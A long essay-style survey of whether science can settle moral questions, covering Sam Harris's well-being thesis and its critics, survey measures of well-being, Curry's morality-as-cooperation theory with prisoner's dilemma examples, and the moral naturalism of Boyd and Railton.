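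Born thought both comparisons failed. A physicist who values logic and evidence can still accept whatever theory the evidence supports, but someone who assumes that only well-being matters has decided the main question in ethics before collecting any data. Medicine would make no sense without the assumption that health is good, because its purpose is to promote health. But it's easy to conceive of a science of morality that doesn't assume well-being is the highest good. There are serious rival theories, and researchers would have to work out which is correct, as physicists do with theories of matter.

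Harris kept his view and replied that no science can justify its own starting points. Physicists can't use physics to prove that logic works, and he doubts that anyone can define causation without circularity. He argued that if physics is still a science, ethics can be one too, even if it rests on an assumption it can't prove. He thinks the assumption that the worst possible misery is bad is as secure as any. He also denied that he had fixed the findings in advance, since researchers would still have to discover which ways of living produce the most well-being.

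Harris added that by "science" he meant the whole effort to form justified beliefs about the world, including the reasoning of a plumber who pressure-tests a pipe. This broad definition makes the book's subtitle easier to defend but less interesting. Van der Merwe observes that if science is the same as knowledge, Harris has told us that knowledge determines values, which is trivial. People who buy a book about how science determines values probably hope to learn something that moral philosophers couldn't have told them, and no one needs scientific research to condemn the Taliban's treatment of women. Van der Merwe also lists Kwame Anthony Appiah and Brian Earp among the critics who object that the premise about well-being is itself unscientific.

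### Is well-being like health?

The comparison with medicine, which Edel also made, is harder to dismiss. Harris restates each objection to his theory as an objection to medicine, and thinks medicine is still a science despite them all. What counts as healthy can vary from person to person. Harris notes that a man who can jump only 30 inches is perfectly healthy, unless he is a professional basketball player who used to jump 40.

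Farquharson and Dello-Iacovo add the case of Jasmuheen, who said she had lived for years on "pranic energy" with little or no food or water. For a television experiment, she agreed to do this under guard in a hotel room. Within 48 hours she was dehydrated and slurring her speech, and after four days the experiment ended on a doctor's advice. She was wrong about how to stay healthy, rather than having an alternative idea of health that deserved respect. Farquharson and Dello-Iacovo think that people who subjugate women for the good of society are wrong in the same way.

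This works when both sides want the same thing. But doctors need to assume only that health is worth having, and they can accept that other things are too. A woman with cancer may delay chemotherapy for a month so that she can dance at her daughter's wedding. Her doctor can think the delay is bad for her health and still find it reasonable. Doctors don't have to decide how much health matters compared with everything else people care about.

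The matching assumption in ethics would be that well-being is worth having, which hardly any moral philosopher denies. Harris needs the much stronger assumption that nothing else is worth having for its own sake, because ethics involves weighing one good against another. Even a doctor who believed that only health mattered would treat patients badly. Logic isn't a good parallel either, because anyone who argues against logic has to use it, whereas Kantians argue against Harris's premise without relying on that premise.

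Harris answers by asking what else could matter. In the book he imagines that we build a perfectly fair society, then learn that it will cause needless misery for millions, which a slightly less fair one would avoid. Most people would surely accept the slight unfairness. But this shows only that a lot of misery can outweigh a little fairness. Warren reverses the case and imagines a comfortable society that could become a little happier by rewarding bad actors and ignoring legitimate grievances. If fairness mattered only as a means to well-being, that decision would be easy, but many people don't find it easy.

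Harris also counts the effects of a bad character among the consequences of an act. A man who kicks a puppy for fun may knock it out of the path of a car, but Harris says a man with such a mind will go on making himself and others miserable. This handles many awkward cases, though only by predicting future misery. Suppose a nurse secretly photographs an unconscious patient, shows nobody and never gets caught. Most people are sure this is wrong without knowing how the nurse's life turns out.

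Harris might be right that right and wrong depend on measurable well-being, and still be wrong that science can show this. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, in *Science and Morality*, grants for the sake of argument that the right act is the one that maximises well-being, that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and that psychologists can measure both. Psychologists could then study the property that makes acts right, but they wouldn't have learned by scientific method that it makes them right. Crisp thinks that how anyone does learn this is a real question for philosophers. In van der Merwe's restatement, what remains of Harris's thesis is that if we want to maximise well-being, and if it consists in measurable brain states, a future neuroscience could strongly inform our moral decisions.

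### How researchers measure well-being

Even the conditional version needs a way to measure well-being. The physicist Sean Carroll objected that he didn't know what a unit of well-being was, and Harris replied that there is no unit of depression either. Harris's reply seems fair, since psychologists study both with questionnaires.

Psychologists measure different things as well-being. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* describes three conceptions they use. Some psychologists take well-being to be a favourable balance of good feelings over bad, and sample people's feelings during daily life. Others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. A third group works from a list of goods, such as competence, relationships, achievement and meaning, and asks people about each.

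The World Happiness Report, the best-known international ranking, relies on people's overall judgement of their lives. Each year the Gallup World Poll asks about 1,000 people in each country to imagine a ladder, with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and to say where they stand. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, averaged the answers for 2023–2025. Finland came first of 147 countries with 7.76 and Afghanistan last with 1.45. Compared with 2006–2010, scores rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41. Among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, scores fell by an average of 0.86 points.

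The same poll measures worry, sadness and anger. Anger has become less common everywhere, but negative feelings overall are becoming more common in every region. So a researcher who equates well-being with how people judge their lives can report that it has risen in most countries, while one who equates it with how people feel has reason to doubt that.

Measuring well-being with a list of goods gives different results again. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 203,000 people in 22 countries, with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Without the financial questions, Indonesia scored highest and Japan lowest, whereas Japan is well above Indonesia on the ladder.

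| Country | Ladder rank (of 147) | Ladder score | Flourishing score, without money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 87 | 5.62 | 8.47 |
| Mexico | 12 | 6.97 | 8.19 |
| Philippines | 56 | 6.21 | 8.11 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 6.69 | 6.88 |
| Turkey | 94 | 5.30 | 6.59 |
| Japan | 61 | 6.13 | 5.93 |

Some of the difference may be technical. People in different countries may use number scales differently, although a Japanese habit of giving modest scores ought to lower Japan's results on both surveys. The interview method also matters. *Not Flourishing*, a working paper that uses data from the same study, looks at countries where researchers collected answers both by telephone and online. Young people reported being happier than other age groups by telephone but less happy online. Researchers can investigate such problems and correct for them.

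No correction can settle which things are parts of well-being, though. VanderWeele (2025), in *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study*, concludes that wealthier countries have fallen behind on meaning, character and relationships. This matters a great deal if those are parts of well-being, and less if they are only possible causes of it. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on whether financial security is a part or a cause, so they report the results both ways, and Israel replaces Mexico in second place when financial security is included.

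Alexandrova calls a finding such as "long commutes lower well-being" a mixed claim. It is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation, but the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. That judgement limits what researchers can find. If they measure well-being by life satisfaction, they will miss a man who complains about everything and is nevertheless doing well, and if they measure it by feelings, they will miss a tortured artist who is doing well because she wholeheartedly endorses her life.

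Alexandrova argues that researchers can't avoid value judgements by making their claims conditional, for example by saying that long commutes lower well-being if well-being is satisfaction with life. They can't test every conception of well-being that people have held, which would include knowledge of God and meditative states, so they have to judge which ones are plausible. Nor can they leave that judgement to philosophers, because the research itself involves small decisions that depend on it, such as what counts as healthy involvement by a parent, or whether to study divorce only as a loss or also as a chance to grow.

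She doesn't think researchers should give up. Psychologists who know what institutions do to orphans can better judge how much attachment matters to a child, so facts can improve value judgements. But she worries that experts will impose an idea of well-being on people who have good reasons to reject it, or rely on one without noticing. She mentions a Treasury economist who told a British civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". She proposes that researchers make their value judgements explicit, check whether their results hold despite disagreement about those judgements, and consult the people concerned.

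Helliwell and colleagues openly explain why they prefer the ladder to an index of their own. An index would reflect their judgement about what to include, and they would rather "let the judgements of individual respondents rule the rankings". This is a good reason, but deference to people's own judgement is also a value, and someone who thinks contented people can be badly off will not share it.

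### Totals and the worst-off

Suppose researchers settled all this and could measure anyone's well-being exactly on a scale from 0 to 10. A town has to route lorries past the homes of Ann, Bill and Carla. Policy A sends every lorry down Carla's street, which leaves Ann and Bill at 9 and Carla at 3. Policy B spreads the lorries evenly and leaves all three at 6. The total is 21 under A and 18 under B, so a council that wants the most well-being will choose A. A council that gives priority to whoever is worst off will choose B, where the lowest score is 6 instead of 3. The scores already include Carla's resentment, her neighbours' guilt and anything else that anyone feels about the decision. The council can't work out from the scores which rule to use, and further measurement would only confirm them.

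Harris's example of the worst possible misery for everyone doesn't help us choose between A and B. His argument shows that a change is good when it makes everyone better off, and both policies are better than leaving all three people at 0. But moving from B to A helps two people and hurts one, and most real policies also have winners and losers. Blackford raised this problem in his report on the competition, asking whether agreement about the very worst world could yield an objective ranking of all the others. Harris answered that the well-being of the whole group is the only global standard, which leaves open whether to judge the group's well-being by the total or by the position of the worst-off.

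Harris compares puzzles about collective well-being to Zeno's argument that nobody can reach the coffeepot, because they must first go half the distance, then half of what is left, and so on. People could still reach their coffeepots, and mathematicians eventually learned to sum the series. But Zeno's puzzle needed a calculation that nobody yet knew how to do, whereas anyone can add up the scores for the lorries. Harris also can't call A and B two peaks of equal height, because each rule ranks one above the other, and someone has to decide where to send the lorries.

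Judging actions only by total well-being has some startling results. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined creatures that would gain far more well-being from devouring us than we would lose. Van der Merwe reports that Harris accepts it would be ethical to sacrifice us to them, but thinks such cases have little to do with real moral problems. Readers who can't accept this have a reason to doubt the rule, though that reason doesn't come from survey data.

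Both rules also assume that Carla matters as much as Ann. In *Can Science Justify Universal Human Rights?*, an entry in Harris's competition, Tom Clark (2014) points out that people dread the worst possible misery for everyone because "everyone" includes them. Their dread shows that each person wants to flourish, but not that each must want the same for others. Harris might say that the Taliban themselves would be better off if they granted women equal rights. Clark replies that slave-owning societies have lasted a very long time, and that rulers who granted equality out of self-interest would still not have accepted that everyone's flourishing matters equally.

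Published rankings need a rule for comparing countries. Helliwell and colleagues rank them by average score, so a country of people like Ann, Bill and Carla would rank higher under policy A, with an average of 7, than under policy B, with 6. In 2023 the World Happiness Report also ranked countries by the gap between their happier and less happy people, and on that list the country would rank higher under policy B. A pollster could ask the public which ranking matters more, but that would measure opinion, as the polls on smacking do.

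## The case that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, a researcher at Oxford, starts with the moral rules people already have and asks what they are for, whereas Harris chose a value, well-being, and asked scientists how to promote it. Curry's theory, morality-as-cooperation, is that moral rules are evolved or invented solutions to the recurrent problems of living together. The abstract of his 2016 chapter, *Morality as Cooperation*, offers "a scientific answer" to the question of what morality is, and a "Periodic Table of Ethics". As an explanation of moral rules, the theory makes predictions that anthropologists can check. It is less clear that we can use it to decide what to do, and people who accept the explanation disagree about that.

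### Games that both sides can win

In a zero-sum game such as poker, one player can win only what others lose, but in a non-zero-sum game all the players can gain. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that natural selection has favoured genes for cooperating for mutual benefit in many species, including ours, whose ancestors have lived in groups for some 50 million years. People then added tools and rules. Curry and colleagues think that these instincts and institutions together are what we call morality.

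Game theorists and biologists have found several kinds of cooperation, and Curry and colleagues match seven of them to seven kinds of moral value.

| Problem | Solution | What people praise |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives carry copies of the same genes | Help them when the shared genes gain more than the help costs | Family values |
| People gain by acting together but have to settle on a plan | Follow conventions and leaders, and stick with the group | Group loyalty |
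| Someone can take a favour and never return it | Return favours and punish cheats | Reciprocity |
| Rivals want the same thing, and a fight would hurt both | Display strength instead of fighting | Bravery |
| A rival is clearly stronger | Give way | Respect for superiors |
| Rivals want something they can divide | Divide it by bargaining power, so equally between equals | Fairness |
| Rivals want something that one of them already holds | Leave it with the holder | Property rights |

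Reciprocity is one solution to a problem of cooperation called the prisoner's dilemma. Joan and Pete farm on either side of a drainage ditch, and each is supposed to clear one end before winter without seeing what the other does. If both do the work, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one does, the shirker gets 5 and the worker gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. In a single year, Joan does better by shirking whatever Pete does, since she gets 5 instead of 3 if he works and 1 instead of 0 if he shirks. The same is true for Pete, so both shirk and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

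Now let δ be the chance, each year, that they will face the same choice again the next year. Each of them decides to keep clearing the ditch until the other shirks, and after that never to clear it again. If Joan always does her share, she can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). If she shirks this year, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Doing her share is at least as good when

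3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. If the chance of another year together is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 to Joan and shirking is worth 9. If the chance is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and shirking about 5.7.

Permanent retaliation is harsh, since missing one year's work because of a bad back could end the arrangement for good. Curry and colleagues mention a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, which copies whatever the other player did last time. With these payoffs, it needs a higher chance of meeting again, two-thirds, because otherwise a player can profit by shirking every other year. Neither strategy is guaranteed to be adopted, because if Joan and Pete each expect the other to shirk every year, each does best by shirking.

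Curry and colleagues use analyses like this to predict that people everywhere will think it morally good to trust others, return favours, show gratitude, make amends and take revenge. They make similar predictions for the other six kinds of cooperation.

### Sixty societies, then 256

Curry and colleagues tested these predictions with the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' writings on hundreds of societies. They used an existing random sample of 60 societies from six regions, including the Maasai and the Highland Scots. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages of cultural data, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

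Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had marked as relevant. The two sets of codes agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for fairness was 0.14, because the third reader had counted any kind of sharing as fairness. The three readers never disagreed about whether a paragraph praised or condemned a behaviour, and they resolved their other differences through discussion.

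That left 962 observations, and in 961 of them people considered the cooperative behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the victims. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues found respect for property in 90% of the societies, family values in 78%, group loyalty in 73%, reciprocity in 72%, respect for superiors in 58%, bravery in 53% and fairness in only 15%. No region differed significantly from the others in how often these values appeared.

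Reading so much text by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to count words. They built dictionaries for the seven values, with entries such as "clan" for family, "gallant" for heroism (which now included generosity) and "split the difference" for fairness. They used these to search 9,653 paragraphs from 256 societies, including the original 60. The program detected fairness in 47% of the societies and group loyalty in 90%, with the other values in between.

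These figures are too high, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. When they checked the program against the paragraphs that people had already coded, it found 110 of the 138 that praised family values but wrongly flagged another 469. It detected fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while human readers had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, so the true figures for the 196 new societies are probably close to those for the first 60. That seems reasonable, but it means the larger study depends on the smaller one and doesn't independently confirm it.

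### What could have counted against the theory

Paul Bloom, a Yale psychologist who also signed the Connecticut statement, wrote one of four comments published with Curry and colleagues' paper. He thought the data original and important but wasn't sure what would falsify the theory. Curry and colleagues had said it would be falsified if a society thought it wrong to help relatives, return favours or do any of the other five cooperative behaviours. They looked for such a society and didn't find one.

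The test was fair but not very risky. Few people would expect to find a society that despised parents for looking after their children, and, as with Hartman's test, rival theories predict the same result. The method also made failure unlikely. The search terms listed in the supplement to *Is it good to cooperate?* include "loyalty", "betray", "coward", "cheat" and "thief", which already express praise or blame in English. Readers were told to count even a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. If nobody had written anything about fairness in a society, Curry and colleagues treated it as missing data. They had a good reason, since they found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, but it meant that the absence of a value from the records could never count against their theory.

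Indifference to one of the seven values would have been a better counterexample than condemnation of it, and Alfano and colleagues may have found a case. An ethnographer of the !Kung San in southern Africa wrote that they attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of honour and take healers as their heroes. (A program that counts words like "honor" and "brave" can't detect that the ethnographer is denying their importance.) Alfano and colleagues also found Bedouin who were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle and Pashtun who encouraged children to steal. The researchers suggest that in all such cases one of the seven values is competing with another. This fits the cattle raid, where courage outweighs property, but no competing value appears in the passage on the !Kung. Curry could say that healing is another way to display skill, but then almost any talent that people admire would support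 the theory.

The replies to the other comments have the same weakness. Bloom objected that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that people outraged at a man for having sex with a pig aren't upset that he is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues answered that sexual morality may be cooperation about sex. Bestiality, for instance, might be shameful because it suggests that a man can't attract a mate. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they said had led to overgrazing and starvation. Curry and colleagues replied that Hindus may see cows as family, as a badge of the group, as deserving gratitude or as a sign of wealth. Any of these explanations could be true, and Curry and colleagues say they need testing, but with seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, it is too easy to find one that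 fits.

Some of their predictions are riskier. They say people judge harm by how it affects cooperation, not as a separate kind of wrong. In their view, people condemn an assault because it is uncooperative, approve of punishment because it supports cooperation, and see harm as neutral in a contest that only one side can win, as in "all's fair in love and war". The last part looks doubtful, since many people condemn killing enemy civilians. Another prediction is that the seven values will vary independently, so someone can care a great deal about family and little about property. According to the Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab*, a questionnaire found evidence of at least seven distinct moral intuitions. This supports the theory more than universal praise does, because most rival theories don't predict this result.

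### Praise is not a ranking

David Wong, a philosopher at Duke, used an example from Confucian thought in his comment on Curry and colleagues. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi thought that a son should follow what is right, even against his father. Both valued family and disapproved of theft, so a survey would record them as agreeing, but they would give the son opposite advice.

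Neither study measured how people rank the seven values. In the 2019 study, readers recorded only whether a value was present. They noticed 18 other passages in which two of the values conflicted, half of which set family against group, and had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group. The 2024 word counts can't be used to rank the values either, because the dictionaries for the values differ in size and in how common their words are. Alfano and colleagues can say that one region's texts use more family words than another's, but not that anyone values family above fairness.

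Curry and colleagues predict that rankings will differ because people will put most weight on whichever kind of cooperation benefits them most where they live. Kinship, for example, should matter less where people mostly deal with strangers. Researchers could test this, and a clear result would be more impressive than the 961 out of 962. It still wouldn't settle what the son should do about the sheep, because each answer could suit the conditions in which people gave it.

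In a footnote, Curry and colleagues propose resolving such conflicts by counting cooperation as bad only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally work together to rob a bank. Disobeying a boss to report a crime can be good for the same reason. To apply this rule to hard cases, such as a family business that hires the owner's lazy nephew, one would need to know what makes one form of cooperation larger than another.

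### Moral foundations and newer work

The best-known rival is moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists. Its original list was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Separate and unequal*, a paper on moral domains, gives a more recent list of six, which splits fairness into treating people equally and rewarding them in proportion to what they contribute. Curry and colleagues object that these lists are ad hoc and leave out family, reciprocity, bravery and property. They also think that care is too general to be one kind of morality and that purity has no explained link to cooperation. But purity may instead be a problem for Curry's theory, which *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review, faults for neglecting disgust. Moral foundations theory has the advantage of including purity, which people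 plainly moralise about, while morality-as-cooperation has a principle for deciding what goes on the list.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026) combined the two theories in *Less Is Moral*. They trained a language model to detect the five moral foundations in text, and gave it scores for Curry's seven values as extra information. Without those scores, the model did worse on kinds of text it hadn't seen in training. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed passages and false alarms, fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on short moral scenarios. The seven values evidently help a program recognise moral language, but the experiment didn't test whether that language exists because of cooperation.

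People follow some moral rules even when breaking them would do more good. Smith and Kurzban had objected that most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, though saving five looks like the greater act of cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that evolved strategies are simple rules that don't involve recalculating the outcome each time. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary game theory to analyze such rules as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. An explanation of this kind could show why the rule against killing is so firm, but it wouldn't settle whether someone should break it to save five people.

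### From what people praise to what they should do

Curry thinks that philosophers have made too much of this gap. *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (Curry, 2006) lists eight supposed mistakes that people call the naturalistic fallacy, including deriving "ought" from "is" and assuming that whatever is natural is good. He agrees that some of these are mistakes, such as Spencer's idea that we should go in the direction of evolution, but denies that his own view involves any of them.

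Curry's view comes from David Hume, who held that we use reason to work out how to achieve ends that come from our passions. For example, if you want to punish cheats, and Derek cheated, then you ought to punish Derek. The "ought" follows from a desire and a fact. Curry adds that evolution gave people desires that promote the common good, and he thinks these desires are what we have always called moral feelings.

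Critics reply that this explains our moral values without justifying them. Curry answers that biologists can explain why sugar tastes sweet to us, and it would make no sense to complain that they haven't shown whether sugar is really sweet, because nothing is sweet apart from how it tastes. In his view, nothing is morally good apart from human psychology either, so the demand for a further justification is senseless. Every justification has to stop somewhere, and his stops at the moral passions.

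The analogy may prove less than Curry wants. Someone who knows why cake tastes sweet still has to decide whether to eat it, and may well follow her dentist's advice instead of her craving. Similarly, a man who learns that his urge for revenge evolved to deter cheats still has to decide whether to act on it. Curry could say that the man's choice will depend on another passion, such as love for his children, and this may accurately describe how people choose. But the man still wouldn't know which passion he should follow, and revenge is on the list of things that people everywhere supposedly consider good.

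Other defenders of the theory claim less. Mark Sloan, a retired aerospace engineer who edits essays on morality for ProSocial World, argued in *Mainstream Science of Morality Contradicts Sam Harris' Central Claim* (2014) that morality as a natural phenomenon has no single ultimate goal, so science can't show that the goal is well-being.

Someone who signs as Mark S sets out the conditional version that follows from this in more detail in posts on the Philosophy Forum, a discussion site. *How Morality as Cooperation Can Help Resolve Moral Disputes* (Mark S, 2025) argues that science can't tell people what their goals should be, but it can tell them that if they want the benefits of cooperation, they ought to follow the norms that produce it. The post compares this to the rest of science, which also gives advice on means.

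This is a sound inference, and it covers a lot of ordinary morality, because nearly everyone wants something that takes cooperation. Edel made a similar point about the means that everyone requires. But the advice no longer applies when the condition fails. Suppose Joan is selling up, and the chance of another year beside Pete is only 0.1. Doing her share of the ditch is now worth about 3.3 to her and shirking about 5.1, so by the same calculation that favoured cooperating before, she now does better to leave Pete's field to flood. Mark S points out that groups punish free-riders by damaging their reputations and that cooperation feels good in itself. These are real but weak reasons for someone who is moving away and doesn't much like Pete.

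The philosopher Philip Kitcher is interested in what keeps people like Joan in line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him on normative guidance, the ability to act on a judgement about how people ought to behave. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that ethics began as a social technology for making up the shortfalls in our ancestors' altruism, and that moral change is progress when it does such work better. This explains why Joan may feel bound to clear the ditch even when it doesn't pay. It also gives a standard for judging rules, though someone could accept Kitcher's history and still ask why the original function of ethics should govern us now. (Whether an evolutionary explanation undermines a moral belief is a separate dispute.)

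Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser go further than the conditional version. Mark S, in *The science of morality's multiple definitions*, quotes their claim that "moral facts are facts about cooperation" and about what supports or undermines it. On this view, it can be true that Joan ought to clear the ditch regardless of what she wants, because shirking undermines cooperation. Without the condition, it becomes more important to know whether cooperation is always good.

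### Outsiders, masters and those who cannot repay

Two petrol stations on the same road can play the same game as Joan and Pete. If both keep their prices high, each gets 3. If one undercuts the other, it gets 5, and a price war leaves both with 1. They can keep prices high if they are likely enough to still be neighbours next year, and drivers pay more as a result. A critic wrote in *The value of conditional oughts in defining moral systems* (2023), a thread on the same forum, that "folk cooperate on immoral acts".

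Curry and colleagues can say that the stations are blocking the larger cooperation of a fair market. But many of the norms they counted as evidence favour insiders. In their instructions to readers, they list taking your group's side in a dispute as an example of group loyalty, and describe respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress* sets out the view that our evolved capacity for morality heavily favours such tribal rules and resists cultural change. Even if that view is too pessimistic, an appeal to larger cooperation helps outsiders only when insiders gain by including them. A strong tribe may gain more by taking a weak tribe's land than by trading with it.

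Mark S responds by dividing norms into three groups. Descriptively moral norms solve problems within a group but may exploit outsiders, universally moral norms solve them without exploiting anyone, and immoral behaviour creates problems of cooperation. He lists "slaves must obey their masters" among the norms that the theory explains, though it would be wrong under his principles because it is exploitative. The distinction is a good one, but game theory shows only that exploitative and non-exploitative norms can both last, not that a slave owner should prefer norms that would require him to free his slaves. Mark S grants that the theory doesn't address goals, and that a group might cooperate to increase general happiness or to exterminate its perceived enemies.

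Deference to superiors raises the problem within a group. Suppose a lord and a tenant both claim a field worth 4, and whoever loses a fight over it would lose 10. If they are evenly matched, each can expect (4 − 10)/2, or −3, from fighting. If the tenant gives way, he gets 0 and the lord gets 4. Both do better than they would by fighting, so this counts as cooperation, and it would still count if the lord had stolen the field from the tenant's father. Appealing to fairness doesn't rule this out, because Curry and colleagues describe one solution to bargaining problems as division in proportion to bargaining power, which gives a lord and a tenant unequal shares. To say that the tenant deserves better, one has to judge the starting positions, which the calculation takes as given.

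Some beings have no bargaining power. A poster called Hanover asked Mark S what his principles imply for those who can't cooperate, such as foetuses, animals and people with severe mental disabilities. Kin selection explains why parents care for their own disabled child, but not why a stranger should. Mark S holds that a moral society would help members who are doing the best they can. A cooperative argument supports this, since anyone might be disabled by an accident and everyone therefore gains from a promise of mutual help. This argument doesn't cover animals. A farmer who torments a stray dog breaks no bargain with it, and if nobody finds out, he loses no one's trust. Most people would still say he does wrong. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab lists sympathy, with honesty, purity and liberty, among the values the theory has yet to explain, and asks whether there might "be more to morality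 than cooperation".

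## The case that moral facts are natural facts

Harris and Curry both start from facts and have trouble getting from them to what anyone ought to do. Ethical naturalists think there is no such gap, because a moral fact is a natural fact, much as the fact that a glass contains water is the fact that it contains H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) calls this one of the most popular views in metaethics, perhaps the most popular. It appeals to philosophers because many of them believe that everything in the world is natural, and many are moral realists. Anyone who accepts both views has to accept moral naturalism.

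A more technical argument starts with two parents who each smack a child. Suppose the two cases match in every natural detail, including the force, the motive, the child's temperament and everything that follows. It seems impossible that one parent did wrong and the other didn't. Naturalists can explain this easily because they think the wrongness is one of the natural details. Non-naturalists need a further explanation, such as moral laws that tie wrongness to natural features, and a few deny that the tie is strictly necessary. This gives naturalism an advantage, but it doesn't establish which natural fact wrongness is. In the 1980s the American philosophers Richard Boyd and Peter Railton made proposals specific enough to investigate.

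### Boyd's comparison with health

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, modelled goodness on health. Sound sleep, steady energy, a good appetite and resistance to infection tend to occur together because some of them help to produce the others and the body has mechanisms that maintain them all. Boyd calls such a group a homeostatic cluster, and he thinks "healthy" refers to the cluster and whatever holds it together. Medical researchers have to discover what belongs in the cluster, since a dictionary can't tell them, and the findings are sometimes unexpected. Even they may be unable to say whether a blind marathon runner is healthier than a sighted man with a bad back. Boyd doesn't count this as a defect. Biologists can't always say where one species ends and the next begins, and a definition that settled every case would hide the fact that species change gradually.

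Boyd proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of the same kind. It consists of things that satisfy important human needs, probably including love and friendship, working with others, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods support each other. For example, a woman with friends finds it easier to start a choir, and the choir brings her more friends. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold the cluster together. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens what holds them together. Boyd compares promoting these goods to designing a car. Comfort, economy and performance can conflict, but a good engineer balances them and may invent something that improves all three.

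Boyd argues that observation plays the same role in ethics as it does in science. We observe how other people fare and how we fare ourselves, and sympathy helps us tell when someone else is badly off. He treats moral intuitions as trained judgements, like an experienced physicist's feel for a problem. Critics object that moral assumptions shape what we notice, and that philosophers merely adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. Boyd replies that scientists do the same. They use their current theories to decide which instruments to trust, and he says this works because those theories are roughly true.

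Ethics needs roughly true beliefs to start from. Boyd thinks we had them, because evolution is unlikely to have left us unable to recognise our own basic needs. He finds moral knowledge easier to explain than knowledge of chemistry, which depended on a lucky seventeenth-century guess that matter consists of particles. His argument is plausible for beliefs about what people need, but less so for the belief that a stranger's needs matter as much as a cousin's, since many societies did not start with that belief.

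On this view, historical events serve as experiments in ethics. Boyd argues that people could see how peculiar slavery was only after they had seen, in the first limited democracies, what self-government did for those who had it. He also expected the first socialist societies to provide data on equality. Most of those states have since collapsed or changed course, and people still draw opposite lessons from them, which suggests that such experiments are hard to interpret.

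Boyd acknowledges that his view rests on optimistic empirical claims, above all that human goods support one another. If they often conflicted, people would need a rule for trading them off, and the cluster doesn't contain one. Where they do conflict, he accepts that some questions have no determinate answer, which may be right but doesn't much help anyone who has to decide.

### Railton's better-informed self

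Railton (1986) begins with what is good for one person. *Moral Realism* describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, character and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton holds that something is good for a person if this better-informed self would want the person to seek it. The facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make it good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only responds to those facts.

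Unlike survey measures of well-being, this account of a person's good implies that Lonnie could be satisfied with his choice and still be wrong about his own good. It also explains why another traveller, Tad, who is equally dehydrated but wants and drinks clear fluids, perks up while Lonnie doesn't. Tad's wants fit his interests better. People can also learn to want what is good for them. Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, happens on a shop that sells 7-Up, and after a few such trips comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, that they will improve with experience, and that they will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike.

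Questions of right and wrong arise when several people's interests are at stake. For Railton, the right act is the one that would be rational from a fully informed point of view that counted everyone's interests equally. He compares the moral "ought" to a builder's. If a roof collapses under snow, a builder may explain that the rafters ought to have been thicker. The builder is stating a fact about what a roof needs to stay up, and that fact helps explain why this one fell. Railton thinks societies are under a pressure similar to the weight of the snow.

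### Ignored interests and unrest

Suppose the owners of a mill ignore the weavers' interest in safe machines and a shorter day. At first everyone in the town, including the weavers, may think the arrangement just. The weavers still get hurt and exhausted, they work with less care, and the foremen find them harder to manage. This may go on for decades if the weavers are scattered, frightened or convinced that nothing can change. But if labour becomes scarce, or they hear of a town where weavers won better terms, they may organise and force the owners to take more account of them. Over time people may come to think it wrong to run a mill in the old way.

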